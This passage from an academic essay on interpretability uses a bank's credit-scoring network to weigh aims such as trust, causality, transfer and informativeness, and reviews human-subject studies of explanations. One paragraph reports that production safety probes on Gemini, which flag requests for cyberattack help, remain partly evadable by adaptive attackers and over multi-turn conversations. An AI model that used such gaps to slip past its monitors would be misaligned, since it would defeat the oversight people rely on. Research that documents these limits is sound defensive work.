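where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The best explanation is the one with the lowest L. There is no single correct explanation of a network on this account, because people can choose different questions. But once they have chosen, nobody's wishes affect which candidate has the lowest error.

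The bank's supervisor, for example, may insist on an explanation with at most two factors. If even the best such explanation predicts the network's behavior poorly, the engineer should tell her that no adequate two-factor explanation exists. She is entitled to prefer short explanations, but her preference doesn't affect how accurate they are.

A bank that dislikes appeals could still rig the choice by admitting only explanations that leave out the postcode and reporting whichever has the lowest error. The proposal doesn't prevent this, but it requires the bank to report the restriction, so an auditor can see that explanations using the postcode were excluded from the start. Asking fewer questions won't make an explanation unique either. If one explanation answers every question exactly, dropping some questions can only add other explanations that do equally well. Even demanding sets of questions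 may leave several incompatible circuits tied.

Kitcher and Salmon's objection still has some force when applied to the class of admissible explanations. An audience can reasonably choose the questions, the length of the explanation and the errors it will tolerate, but not whether a network stores information linearly. Accepted science has not settled this yet, so two researchers may ask the same question about the same network, with the same data, and arrive at different algorithms because only one of them allows non-linear maps. Van Fraassen's rule of following accepted science therefore doesn't help them decide which maps to allow.

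Replacing the audience with an objective causal relation would not solve this problem, since Sutter and colleagues showed that a relation of exactly that kind is almost empty. A realist who believes that the network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. If new cases and null baselines do not distinguish between the two researchers' algorithms, the realist and the pragmatist should both say that they don't know, as Dick could have in the smoking example.

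## Do the aims set by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim carry over to a network's internals?

An audience may choose which questions to ask about a network, and its choice depends on what it hopes to do with the answers. Two papers that predate the research on circuits set out those hopes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant or why it mattered. He starts from the observation that anyone can score a model's accuracy using only its predictions and the right answers. People who also want an interpretation must therefore care about something that the score leaves out. He finds five such aims in the literature:

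- Trust, which can mean anything from confidence in a model's accuracy to willingness to hand decisions over to it.
- Causality, the hope of learning from a model what causes what in the world.
- Transferability, or continued good performance when conditions differ from those in training.
- Informativeness, which matters when a model is there to help people decide and they need more from it than an output.
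- Fair and ethical decisions, which include giving people an explanation they can contest. Lipton thinks such an explanation must make claims that evidence could refute, and that people then need a way to get the decision changed.

Lipton separates these aims from the properties that supposedly serve them, which fall into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency has three forms. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. The third form, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training process, for instance a proof that it will always arrive at the same solution. Post-hoc explanations, such as a verbal reason, a picture or a list of similar cases, may help people without showing them how the model works. Research on features and circuits tries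 to make a network decomposable after training, so it falls somewhere between the two groups.

A property that makes a model easier to interpret, such as readable weights, may not serve the aim of interpreting it. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination is easy to read, but it may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Lipton therefore asks researchers who offer post-hoc explanations to state an objective and show that the explanation achieves it.

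### Problems that nobody has fully specified

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human or present it in terms a human can understand. This definition leaves out automated checkers as an audience. Their list of aims overlaps with Lipton's and includes fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, causality, usability and trust. Researchers have formal definitions for some of these, especially fairness and privacy, and can work on them without interpretability. Where there is no formal definition, Doshi-Velez and Kim think explanations can help people judge whether a system meets the aim. They also propose several levels of tests for explanations, some with human participants and some without.

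Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think every system needs explaining. Ad servers, machines that sort mail by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance systems don't, they say, because either mistakes have no serious consequences or people have studied and tested the problem enough to rely on the system. They think explanation is needed when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, because engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but they can't calculate the effect of a requirement they left out of the problem statement.

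They describe five situations of this kind. A scientist wants knowledge but cannot say in advance what form it will take. An engineer cannot list every way a complex system might fail. Someone who wants a fair lending model may have a notion of fairness too abstract to program, or may overlook a bias. A system may optimise a proxy for the real goal, as when a clinical program optimises cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep taking the treatment. And two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict, so that people have to settle the trade-off case by case.

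An explanation can make the effects of these gaps visible, though it doesn't fill them. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest, as a hypothesis for experiments, that people may need different explanations depending on whether the gap is in the inputs, the costs, the model's structure or its training.

Applied to the bank, the first four of Lipton's aims lead to quite different questions:

| Aim | Why-question | Who might ask it | Evidence from internals |
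|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Why is the network right about these applicants and wrong about those? | A loan officer deciding when to rely on it | A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones in new cases |
| Causality | Why do people who have just changed jobs default more often? | An economist studying borrowers | At most a hypothesis, to be tested on borrowers |
| Transferability | Why does the network predict well here, and would that reason hold abroad? | An engineer preparing it for another country | A mechanism that works the same way on foreign applications |
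| Informativeness | None until somebody supplies one | Anyone | Depends on the question |

### Does finding a mechanism justify trust?

Lipton points out that if trusting a model only means expecting it to perform well, a good accuracy record is enough and interpretability has no purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim list aircraft collision avoidance among the systems that need no explanation, and it is also their example of a trusted system. GPT-2 small prefers the right name in more than 99% of Wang and colleagues' sentences, and knowing which attention heads are responsible does not change that figure.

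Trust can also mean feeling at ease with a model. A circuit diagram may well produce this feeling, but a saliency map from a network with random weights may too, so the feeling is poor evidence.

A third sense of trust matters when training rewards something other than what people want. In Lipton's example, the police may trust a model to forecast crime rates accurately but not to account for racial bias in its data or for the effect of its forecasts on where officers make arrests. Finding a mechanism can help here, though it supports distrust more easily than trust. If the bank's engineer finds a component that penalises postcodes, she has a reason not to rely on the network, but if she finds none, the network may still use postcodes in a way she missed.

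Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as people intend. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, they argue that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model optimises for. Even if they are right that interpretability is necessary for that kind of trust, how much of it would be enough remains an open question.

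Lipton's last sense of trust is willingness to give up control, which depends on which cases a model gets right as well as how many. If it makes mistakes only where people would make them too, people lose nothing by relying on it. If it fails on cases that people find easy, someone should keep watching it. Research on internals has produced some of its most usable results here. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies language models that lose track of which item in a text goes with which. In all six models tested, a probe trained once on the activations and then left unchanged detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did. It stayed better when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interfering material changed, with an average advantage of 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.065 to 0.136). With two of these changes at once, it kept its advantage in five of the six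 models. Correcting the activations whenever the probe and the output disagreed also raised accuracy on all eight models in a related test.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a similar signal in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* to decide when to rely on a probe. Their probes read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They accept the probe's result when its score is very high or very low, and otherwise have a language model read the request and decide. Sending 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars are wide.

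In both studies, the reason for trust is a record of successes and failures on new cases. The internals provided a useful signal, but nobody had to know how the network computes its answers.

### Causes in the network and causes in the world

Lipton's second aim is to learn about the world from a model. Researchers hope, for example, that a model trained on medical records will suggest what causes a disease. He warns that such a model learns associations, and that an unobserved factor may cause both of the things it associates. Interpreting the model can still give scientists hypotheses to test.

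Intervening on a network does not remove this limitation. Suppose that one applicant in ten is seriously ill, that illness makes people both change jobs and default, and that changing jobs has no effect of its own on default. The bank has no health records.

| | Share who changed jobs | Share who default |
|---|---|---|
| Ill (10% of applicants) | 80% | 40% |
| Healthy (90%) | 10% | 5% |

About 21% of people who changed jobs default, compared with about 6% of those who didn't. A network that sees only job changes will learn to give these groups scores of 0.21 and 0.06. If the engineer overwrites the activation that records a job change, the score falls from 0.21 to 0.06, so she has found a cause of the score. But if every applicant had stayed in the same job, the overall default rate would still have been 8.5%.

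Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of "causality" exposes this mistake. They use the word to mean that the change in output a model predicts after some alteration will also occur in the real system. The engineer's prediction holds if the real system is the network and fails if it is the population of borrowers. Anyone who calls an interpretation "causal" therefore has to say which system they mean.

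### What the audits counted

Claims about causes inside a network need support too. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, ask researchers to state their identification assumptions, as economists do. These are the conditions that must hold before a measured effect can single out the claimed cause. Someone who uses activation patching to identify a circuit assumes, among other things, that the chosen components cover every route to the behaviour and that patching does not activate a normally dormant route. A large effect doesn't confirm either assumption, because it may have come through the dormant route. In a 2024 study that Lin and Liu discuss, patching the direction that seemed to carry a known feature changed the model's behaviour as expected, but activating a different direction had the same effect.

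Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed such assumptions in part and four not at all. Five offered a validation score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without stating what else had to be true, and three more did so partly. None tested whether its assumptions were false, though three checked how sensitive their results were. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field.

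In a larger audit of 30 papers, two coders again recorded no dedicated sections. They found that 19 papers used a validation score in place of assumptions under a strict rule for settling disagreements, and 26 did under a looser one. Under the strict rule, all six papers on sparse autoencoders did this, compared with two of seven on activation patching. But the coders had only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract seldom shows which sections a paper contains, so the first audit is better evidence that dedicated sections are absent. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers are unclear, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear.

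Joshi and colleagues studied 186 claims and found that 47% to 54% could be read as exceeding their evidence. The lower figure does not count conventional phrases such as "the circuit" as overstatement. Language models coded the claims and treated hedged ones as unhedged. The rate averaged 64% in 16 papers on discovering circuits and 35% in seven applied papers. Perhaps researchers with a definite use in mind are more careful about what they claim. But seven papers is a small sample, and the coders had the paper by Kramár and colleagues as a worked example of careful wording.

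Both audits concern causation inside the network. Better disclosure would make it clearer why the bank's network gave a score of 0.21, but it would not help answer the economist's question about borrowers.

### Which findings survive a change of conditions?

Lipton's main example of failed transfer is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, who did die less often in the hospital's records because doctors treated them more aggressively. If the hospital had used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, these patients would have lost the care that protected them. An interpretation that revealed the role of asthma could help a doctor catch this problem in time. But a model can also transfer well without being explainable, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* notes.

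Research on internals adds a second problem, because a finding about a network may fail to transfer to new inputs even when the network itself does. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* with probes on Gemma-2-9B, a language model. They trained some probes on raw activations and others on features found by a sparse autoencoder, then tested both kinds on altered inputs, such as translated sentences or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Across eight tasks, the probes on raw activations generally held up better.

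One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. They had also suspected that the probe relied on irrelevant features, but removing these raised the score by only 0.024.

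Whether this counts as a failure depends on the question being asked, because the feature detects the English phrase very well but the concept badly. If all the training sentences are in English, they can't show which of the two the feature detects. Joshi and colleagues similarly attribute the study's result to training data that did not determine which features should generalise, and they see no reason to give up on sparse autoencoders.

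*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for some of these failures. A network can represent more concepts than it has activation dimensions by letting their patterns overlap. If there are a million concepts and 100 are active at a time, a suitable non-linear method needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear probe needs about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096. A linear probe may therefore work on familiar combinations of concepts but fail on new ones.

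Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which they knew the true concepts. In a simple version, the training data pair the first concept with the second and the second with the third, and the test pairs the first with the third. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both did badly on new combinations. Keeping the patterns an autoencoder had learned but searching for the best combination of them for each input did not solve the problem. When the researchers used the true patterns instead, the search recovered the concepts almost perfectly. The main problem was therefore the learned patterns, many of which pointed in the wrong directions. Nobody has the true patterns for a real language model, but searching with learned patterns beat one common type of autoencoder on all eight datasets they tried with Gemma-2-2B.

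The main difficulty for Kramár and colleagues was the change from short requests to long ones. Many probes average a score over all the words, so a harmful passage has little effect on the score of a long document. Suppose that harmful words score 5, other words score −1, and any average above 0 raises an alarm. Ten harmful words in a text of 20 give an average of 2, but the same ten in a text of 10,000 give −0.99. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring positions instead, which worked much better on long texts. To transfer more broadly, the probes also needed varied training data. These methods did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe, and multi-turn conversations remained a partial problem. Even so, the findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

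So the results are mixed, and a probe that still works after one change may fail after another. It would help to know when a network is processing unfamiliar inputs. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that such inputs activate more of a sparse autoencoder's features than familiar ones do, and that the autoencoder often reconstructs their activations less accurately. An engineer could use this as a warning before sending foreign applications through the network. She would still have to check whether the network handles them poorly or only the autoencoder does, since the autoencoder has its own training data.

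### Informative about what?

Lipton illustrates informativeness with the example of a student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. If he only names a conference, he has answered her question, but she can't combine his knowledge with her own. Lipton adds that an interpretation can be informative without revealing anything about how a model works, as when a diagnostic model shows a doctor similar past cases.

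Measuring this aim as the amount by which an explanation reduces uncertainty requires choosing a question that the audience is uncertain about. Suppose the bank's engineer reports that the network uses postcodes. An auditor who thought this as likely as not gains one bit of information, the most that a yes-or-no question allows. An applicant who wants to know whether her savings would count in her favour gains no information about that. We could avoid choosing a question by measuring how much an explanation reveals about everything the network does, but then a complete copy of the weights would score higher than any written explanation.

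Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that shows the same thing with real data. It distinguished text by ChatGPT from text by people with a score of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A linguist would learn almost nothing from the feature about how machines write, but whoever maintains the dataset could learn from it that the data is flawed. An ordinary probe revealed the same flaw, so the maintainer could have learned this without a sparse autoencoder.

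Descriptions of features raise a similar difficulty. Another feature picked out places in Italy almost perfectly, but its automatically written description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who wanted a detector could use the feature and ignore the description, but the description would mislead someone who wanted to know what the network represents.

Orgad and colleagues recommend that researchers name the audience for a finding and the decision it should support. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who thought the work insufficiently actionable. But an explanation can be informative without supporting a decision, and Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value. A circuit can inform a scientist who wants to know how GPT-2 small chooses a name, even if she takes no action afterwards.

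### When one aim gets in the way of another

An explanation that informs the applicant may make the network less reliable for the bank. Lipton observes that people can improve their credit ratings by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which lowers their debt ratio without making them any better at repaying. Whether an explanation has this effect depends on what causes default. If high debt leads to default, an applicant who learns that debt counts against her and pays it down becomes a safer borrower. In the example with illness, an applicant who learns that job changes count against her can delay changing jobs until the loan comes through, which improves her score without changing her risk.

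Readable explanations may also perform worse. Kantamneni and colleagues used probes with 16 features for interpretability and 128 for accuracy, which generally rose with the number of features. A loan officer who needs reliable warnings should prefer the larger probe, but an auditor who has to read the features may settle for the smaller one.

Trust can mean feeling at ease with a model or getting good results from it, and these can conflict. Lipton worries that transparent models might win doctors over in the short term but hold back better care later. He also warns that post-hoc explanations designed to reassure an audience may be plausible but false. He compares this to admissions officers attributing their decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when these words conceal racial or gender discrimination.

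Similar past cases can be informative, as in Lipton's diagnostic example. At a bank, however, these cases are other people's loan records, and Doshi-Velez and Kim count privacy among the aims. A rule could require the bank to remove names and other details, but the more the bank removes, the less the applicant can learn from the comparison.

Even two engineers working on the same network may need different things from its features. According to Joshi and colleagues, a detector needs only a description of the activations that lets a linear boundary separate the two classes, even if that description mixes several concepts. Someone editing one piece of the model's knowledge has to isolate the relevant concept. A feature that mixes postcodes with income could therefore be good enough to flag doubtful refusals. But an engineer who suppressed it to stop the network using postcodes would also change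 how the network treats income.

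## What happens when explanations are tested on the people meant to use them?

Claims about what an applicant, an auditor or an engineer needs from an explanation are partly predictions about people, so researchers can test them. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how closely the task resembles the real one.

In an application-grounded evaluation, professionals use the explanation to do their work. A bank could give its auditors explanations of why applications were refused and count how many discriminatory refusals they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well human-produced explanations help with the same task. This tests directly whether an explanation serves one audience for one purpose, but it is slow and expensive, and a result about auditors may not hold for applicants.

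A human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simpler task. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what change to the input would change the output. Researchers can recruit more people this way and isolate one factor, such as time pressure. But a volunteer with no loan at stake may use an explanation differently from someone applying for one.

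In a functionally grounded evaluation, researchers score explanations without involving people, using a formal proxy such as how few inputs an explanation mentions. Faithfulness scores for circuits are another such proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies work best once experiments with people have validated them, because researchers can't learn anything about an audience from a proxy alone. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing networks, reported that researchers in that area rarely ran application-grounded evaluations.

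### Seeing a model's formula

In the largest of the early experiments, lay people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 online workers for four experiments. All participants in an experiment saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predicted prices. The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs or eight and whether participants could see its formula. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

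People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a hidden eight-input model. They would have gained by following it, since on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were. The third experiment used a more direct measure:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is a participant's estimate before seeing the model's prediction m, and u₂ is the estimate afterwards. Someone who ignores the model scores 0, and someone who adopts its prediction scores 1. Again, the two groups did not differ significantly.

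The researchers also included apartments that the model badly mispriced. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The third experiment showed no such difference, perhaps because participants had written down their own estimates before they saw the model.

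Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's details distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned about half of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. They also stopped asking people to guess the model's output, in case that guess pulled their own estimates towards it. As before, among people who weren't warned, those who saw the formula corrected the model less than those who didn't. Among people who were warned, the researchers found no significant difference.

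### Data scientists and their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave one of two common tools to data scientists, who might be expected to use explanations better than non-specialists. One tool was a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input so that people can inspect each one. The other was SHAP, a software package that computes Shapley values for more complicated models.

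Both models predicted income from census data in which the researchers had planted faults. For example, they had replaced the ages of one in ten high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company worked with the data while the researchers watched. On average they identified 2.5 of six problems, and only four noticed the age problem. Yet the participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump, could not explain it, and concluded that it made sense.

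That chart correctly showed how the model treated age. The participant mistakenly took an accurate answer to "what does the model do?" as a reason to think the model was right.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it significantly less ready for deployment. Across all groups, only 18.3% rated the model's readiness low. More experienced participants were less inclined to deploy it. Since everyone had a tool, the study can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one.

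### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked which explanations help people predict a model's outputs. They tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected over 2,100 responses about two networks. One network judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

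In one of Hase and Bansal's two tests, participants studied 16 examples of a network's outputs and predicted its output for new cases, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again. In the other test, they saw an input and its output and predicted what the network would do with an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the network was wrong half the time, so participants could not succeed just by guessing the true answer. They attribute any improvement to the explanations, though a second attempt at the same cases may also have helped.

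Only two of the five methods clearly improved accuracy, each in one setting:

- LIME, which approximates a network near one input by a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20).
- A method that shows a similar example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 10 points (roughly 1 to 18).

Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons. Even if no method worked, about one comparison would, on average, pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so two successes are fairly weak evidence.

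In one of the failures, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. A method called Anchor explained this with a rule that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating. Participants then had to predict the rating of a version with three words changed, including "bittersweet". The rule no longer applied, so they couldn't use it to predict that the rating would become negative. The method had given them a sufficient condition for the positive rating, but their question was what that rating depended on.

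*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw GPT-4's explanations of its own answers, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. GPT-4 is an old model, but this gap suggests that asking users how well they understand may be an unreliable way to evaluate newer models too. Researchers also can't simply replace the people with language models, which can bypass the explanations, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026).

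### Liking an explanation and deciding well with it

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in participants' prediction accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The study therefore found no evidence that people could tell which explanations helped them. A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions.

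Researchers still measure satisfaction. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared two ways of explaining why a system had flagged a review as fake. Participants rated explanations in sentences higher than highlighted words on all six qualities, including satisfaction and understandability. The ratings did not separate these qualities well, so the paper presents their ranking as provisional.

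*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025), a small qualitative study of the same task, suggests that highlighting fails to show people why the words matter. Some participants who saw only the highlighted words invented reasons for them that had nothing to do with the model. When a language model suggested the broader pattern behind a word, participants became more selective about when to rely on the prediction. The study describes how people reasoned, which a satisfaction score can't do, but it doesn't establish that they caught more fake reviews.

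Satisfaction does matter if people won't use a system they can't follow. In *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 finance professionals, who treated accuracy and legal compliance as prerequisites and ease of understanding as a condition for adopting a system. These are stated priorities, and a bank's staff could adopt a system for its clear explanations and then misuse it, as some of Kaur's participants misused their charts.

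Predicting a model well doesn't guarantee good decisions either. The people who best predicted the apartment model priced apartments no better than others. But explanations can improve decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming the model was also right on 60% of the questions people saw.

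| Help from the AI system | Agreed when it was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert explanations | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanations | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the language model's explanations made people more accurate than the model alone. Even with these explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. The study, subtitled "Different Strategies for Different Tasks", limits this ranking to the LSAT.

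The results probably differ from those of the apartment experiments partly because the explanations answer different questions. An explanation of an LSAT answer gives reasons to think the answer is correct, and readers can check them against the text without knowing anything about the model. The apartment formula shows how the model reached its price, but people need other knowledge to judge whether an apartment is worth that much. A language model's argument could therefore help people with the LSAT by giving good reasons for an answer, even if it were a false account of how the model chose that answer.

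People may also prefer to read the evidence directly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked facts with an AI system's help and could open the documents it had used. Those who said they relied more on the system tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the documents. The experiment does not show whether reading explanations made people rely on the system or whether people already inclined to rely on it chose to read the explanations.

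### Does the difference come from the audience or the task?

If explanations are relative to audiences, the same explanation should sometimes help one group and mislead another. Most of these experiments can't show this because they varied the explanation but studied only one kind of participant.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured participants' accuracy and their false trust, which means believing a wrong answer from the AI system. Participants rated each problem as one they could answer immediately, might solve given more time, or couldn't solve. A summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful kind of explanation tested for problems they might have solved, but not for problems they could answer immediately. When they couldn't solve a problem, they did much better with the summary than with the solution alone. Arguments for and against the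 answer worked best for problems they might have solved, and also reduced false trust on problems they couldn't solve.

This fits van Fraassen's theory rather well. The groups differ in what people already know about a particular problem, so the same person can be in different groups for different problems. But the groups are based on participants' own ratings. The problems they found impossible may also have differed in other ways, such as how often the AI got them wrong, so background knowledge may not explain the whole pattern.

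The apartment experiments contain a sharper contrast between researchers and participants, although nobody planned it as a test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented their most misleading apartments by reading the model's formula and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price. Seeing the same formula made lay people worse at correcting the resulting errors. The researchers knew more about statistics, but they were also looking for errors while the participants were estimating prices. The fourth experiment suggests that this difference in task mattered, because a warning about the odd combination of rooms removed the formula's harmful effect without teaching anyone statistics.

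Expertise affects how easily people take in an explanation. In *CafGa* (2025), experts rated a tool for explaining language models 5.0 on average for ease of use and non-experts rated it 3.0, though both groups said it helped them. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes a study in which only machine learning experts came to understand the learning process better. Hempel could accept these findings as a matter of presentation.

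The traditional view has a practical counterpart in the system described in *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026). The system takes one fixed set of SHAP values about a patient's risk of diabetes or stroke and uses language models to write it up separately for clinicians, patients and data scientists. Another language model checks each text. In one case it rejected a draft that listed high blood pressure and gender as reasons for a positive prediction, when both had lowered the score. Readers preferred the system's texts to those of 11 alternatives when the texts were written for clinicians or patients, but simpler prompts did better for data scientists.

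Audiences can need different facts, not only different wording. The system's rules forbid advice about treatment or lifestyle, so a patient who asks how she could lower her risk gets no answer, however well the text suits her. A survey of which text people prefer cannot reveal that she needs this information.

### The missing comparisons

An experiment would have to vary both audience and task to separate their effects. In the bank's case, researchers could recruit applicants and auditors, then tell some people in each group that the postcode raised the score and tell the others which internal component was responsible. They would then randomly assign each person either to decide whether to contest one refusal or to look for discrimination across many refusals.

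If auditors gain more from the component than applicants do only because the two groups normally have different jobs, the difference should shrink when both groups do the same job. If it remains, the researchers should check whether both groups understood the explanation. If both did, the difference would support the view that an explanation's value depends on its audience, as Achinstein and the payoff measure of goodness imply. It would not settle whether a fact can explain something for one person and not for another, because a traditionalist could reply that being more useful does not make a fact more explanatory.

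None of the experiments above crosses explanation, audience and task in this way. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table of results with a row for each real task and a column for each method, but this table would not separate audience from task either. One of their examples is how well small decision trees help doctors identify young pneumonia patients, which puts the audience (doctors) and the task (identifying the patients) in the same row.

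Such an experiment would also need many participants. Hase and Bansal's estimates for a single method were typically uncertain by about 9 percentage points in either direction. If two audiences were each measured that precisely, the difference between them would be uncertain by about 13 points (9 × √2), so a study of that size could easily miss a 10-point difference.

The explanations in these experiments were mostly formulas, attributions and text, whereas research on internals produces features and circuits. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Schut and others that used patterns in a network's activations to find new chess concepts that human players could learn. This is evidence that findings from internals can help people, though the players learned about chess, not about when the network would make a mistake. A more relevant test for the bank would give some engineers a circuit,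 others an attribution and others only the network's inputs and outputs, and measure how often each group repaired a planted fault without creating another. Auditors could then use the same materials to look for discrimination.

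## Is "interpretability" one concept or several?

Researchers have tested what they call interpretability by asking people to predict a model's output, price apartments, find planted faults and rate explanations. The word doesn't name a single property, because what helps people on one of these tests doesn't help them on most of the others. For example, people who could predict a model's apartment prices well were no better at pricing apartments themselves.

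These results fit Lipton's view that people use "interpretability" for different aims and different properties of models, so the word names no single thing. The results don't prove him right, however, because a single concept can have parts that vary separately. Physical fitness includes strength and endurance, for example, and doctors can define it even though some strong athletes lack endurance.

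### Dropping the word, or tying it to a role

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan would rather do without a definition of interpretability. According to *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020), she thinks that looking for one encourages people to treat more transparency as the answer to every problem caused by opaque models, when other solutions exist. The probes Google uses in Gemini support her view, because their designers used a record of errors to decide when to rely on them, without explaining how Gemini works. Grote makes a similar argument about medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks a model's opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens one of two purposes: making sure the model works in new settings, and helping clinicians make good decisions with it. Explaining the model is one way to protect these purposes, but hospitals can also use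 evidence that it is reliable, or choose a model simple enough to read.

Some aims have no such substitute. A scientist who wants to know how GPT-2 small chooses a name wants the explanation itself, and an applicant contesting a refusal needs a reason she can dispute. Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's claim about other solutions compelling, but they reply that defining the word may still be worthwhile, especially while people confuse "interpretable" with "explainable" and "understandable".

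Tomsett and colleagues (2018) and Zednik (2021) keep the word "interpretability" but tie it to who is asking. Zednik sets out what kinds of knowledge different stakeholders should have, and treats explanations as the way to acquire it. This is better than asking whether the bank's network is interpretable without saying to whom. But a stakeholder's role doesn't determine what they ask. The same applicant may ask both what to change before she reapplies and whether the refusal was fair, while an engineer and an auditor may both ask whether the network uses postcodes.

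Thinking in roles can also mislead people about which facts belong in an answer. Some say, for example, that applicants have no interest in a model's inner workings. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, considers this ambiguous. He classifies explanations by which part of machine learning somebody wants explained and which part does the explaining. Applied to the bank, his scheme gives:

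| Why-question | What needs explaining | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this applicant score 0.23? | One output | The trained network |
| Why does the network penalise people who have just changed jobs? | How its outputs depend on its inputs | The trained network and the procedure that trained it |
| Why do such people default? | The borrowers | The network, alongside other evidence |

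The applicant wants the network's output explained, not its weights. The weights may still help explain that output, and examining them may reveal something that inputs and outputs alone could not. A bank that never looks inside its network because applicants don't ask about weights has confused what needs explaining with what can help explain it.

Questions in the same row can still differ in their contrast class, and Räz points out that people may contrast models as well as inputs. For example, the applicant might ask why this year's network refused her when last year's would have accepted her. Räz allows explanations to depend partly on the audience but rejects the view that interpretability is purely subjective.

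### A general concept, with a blank in it

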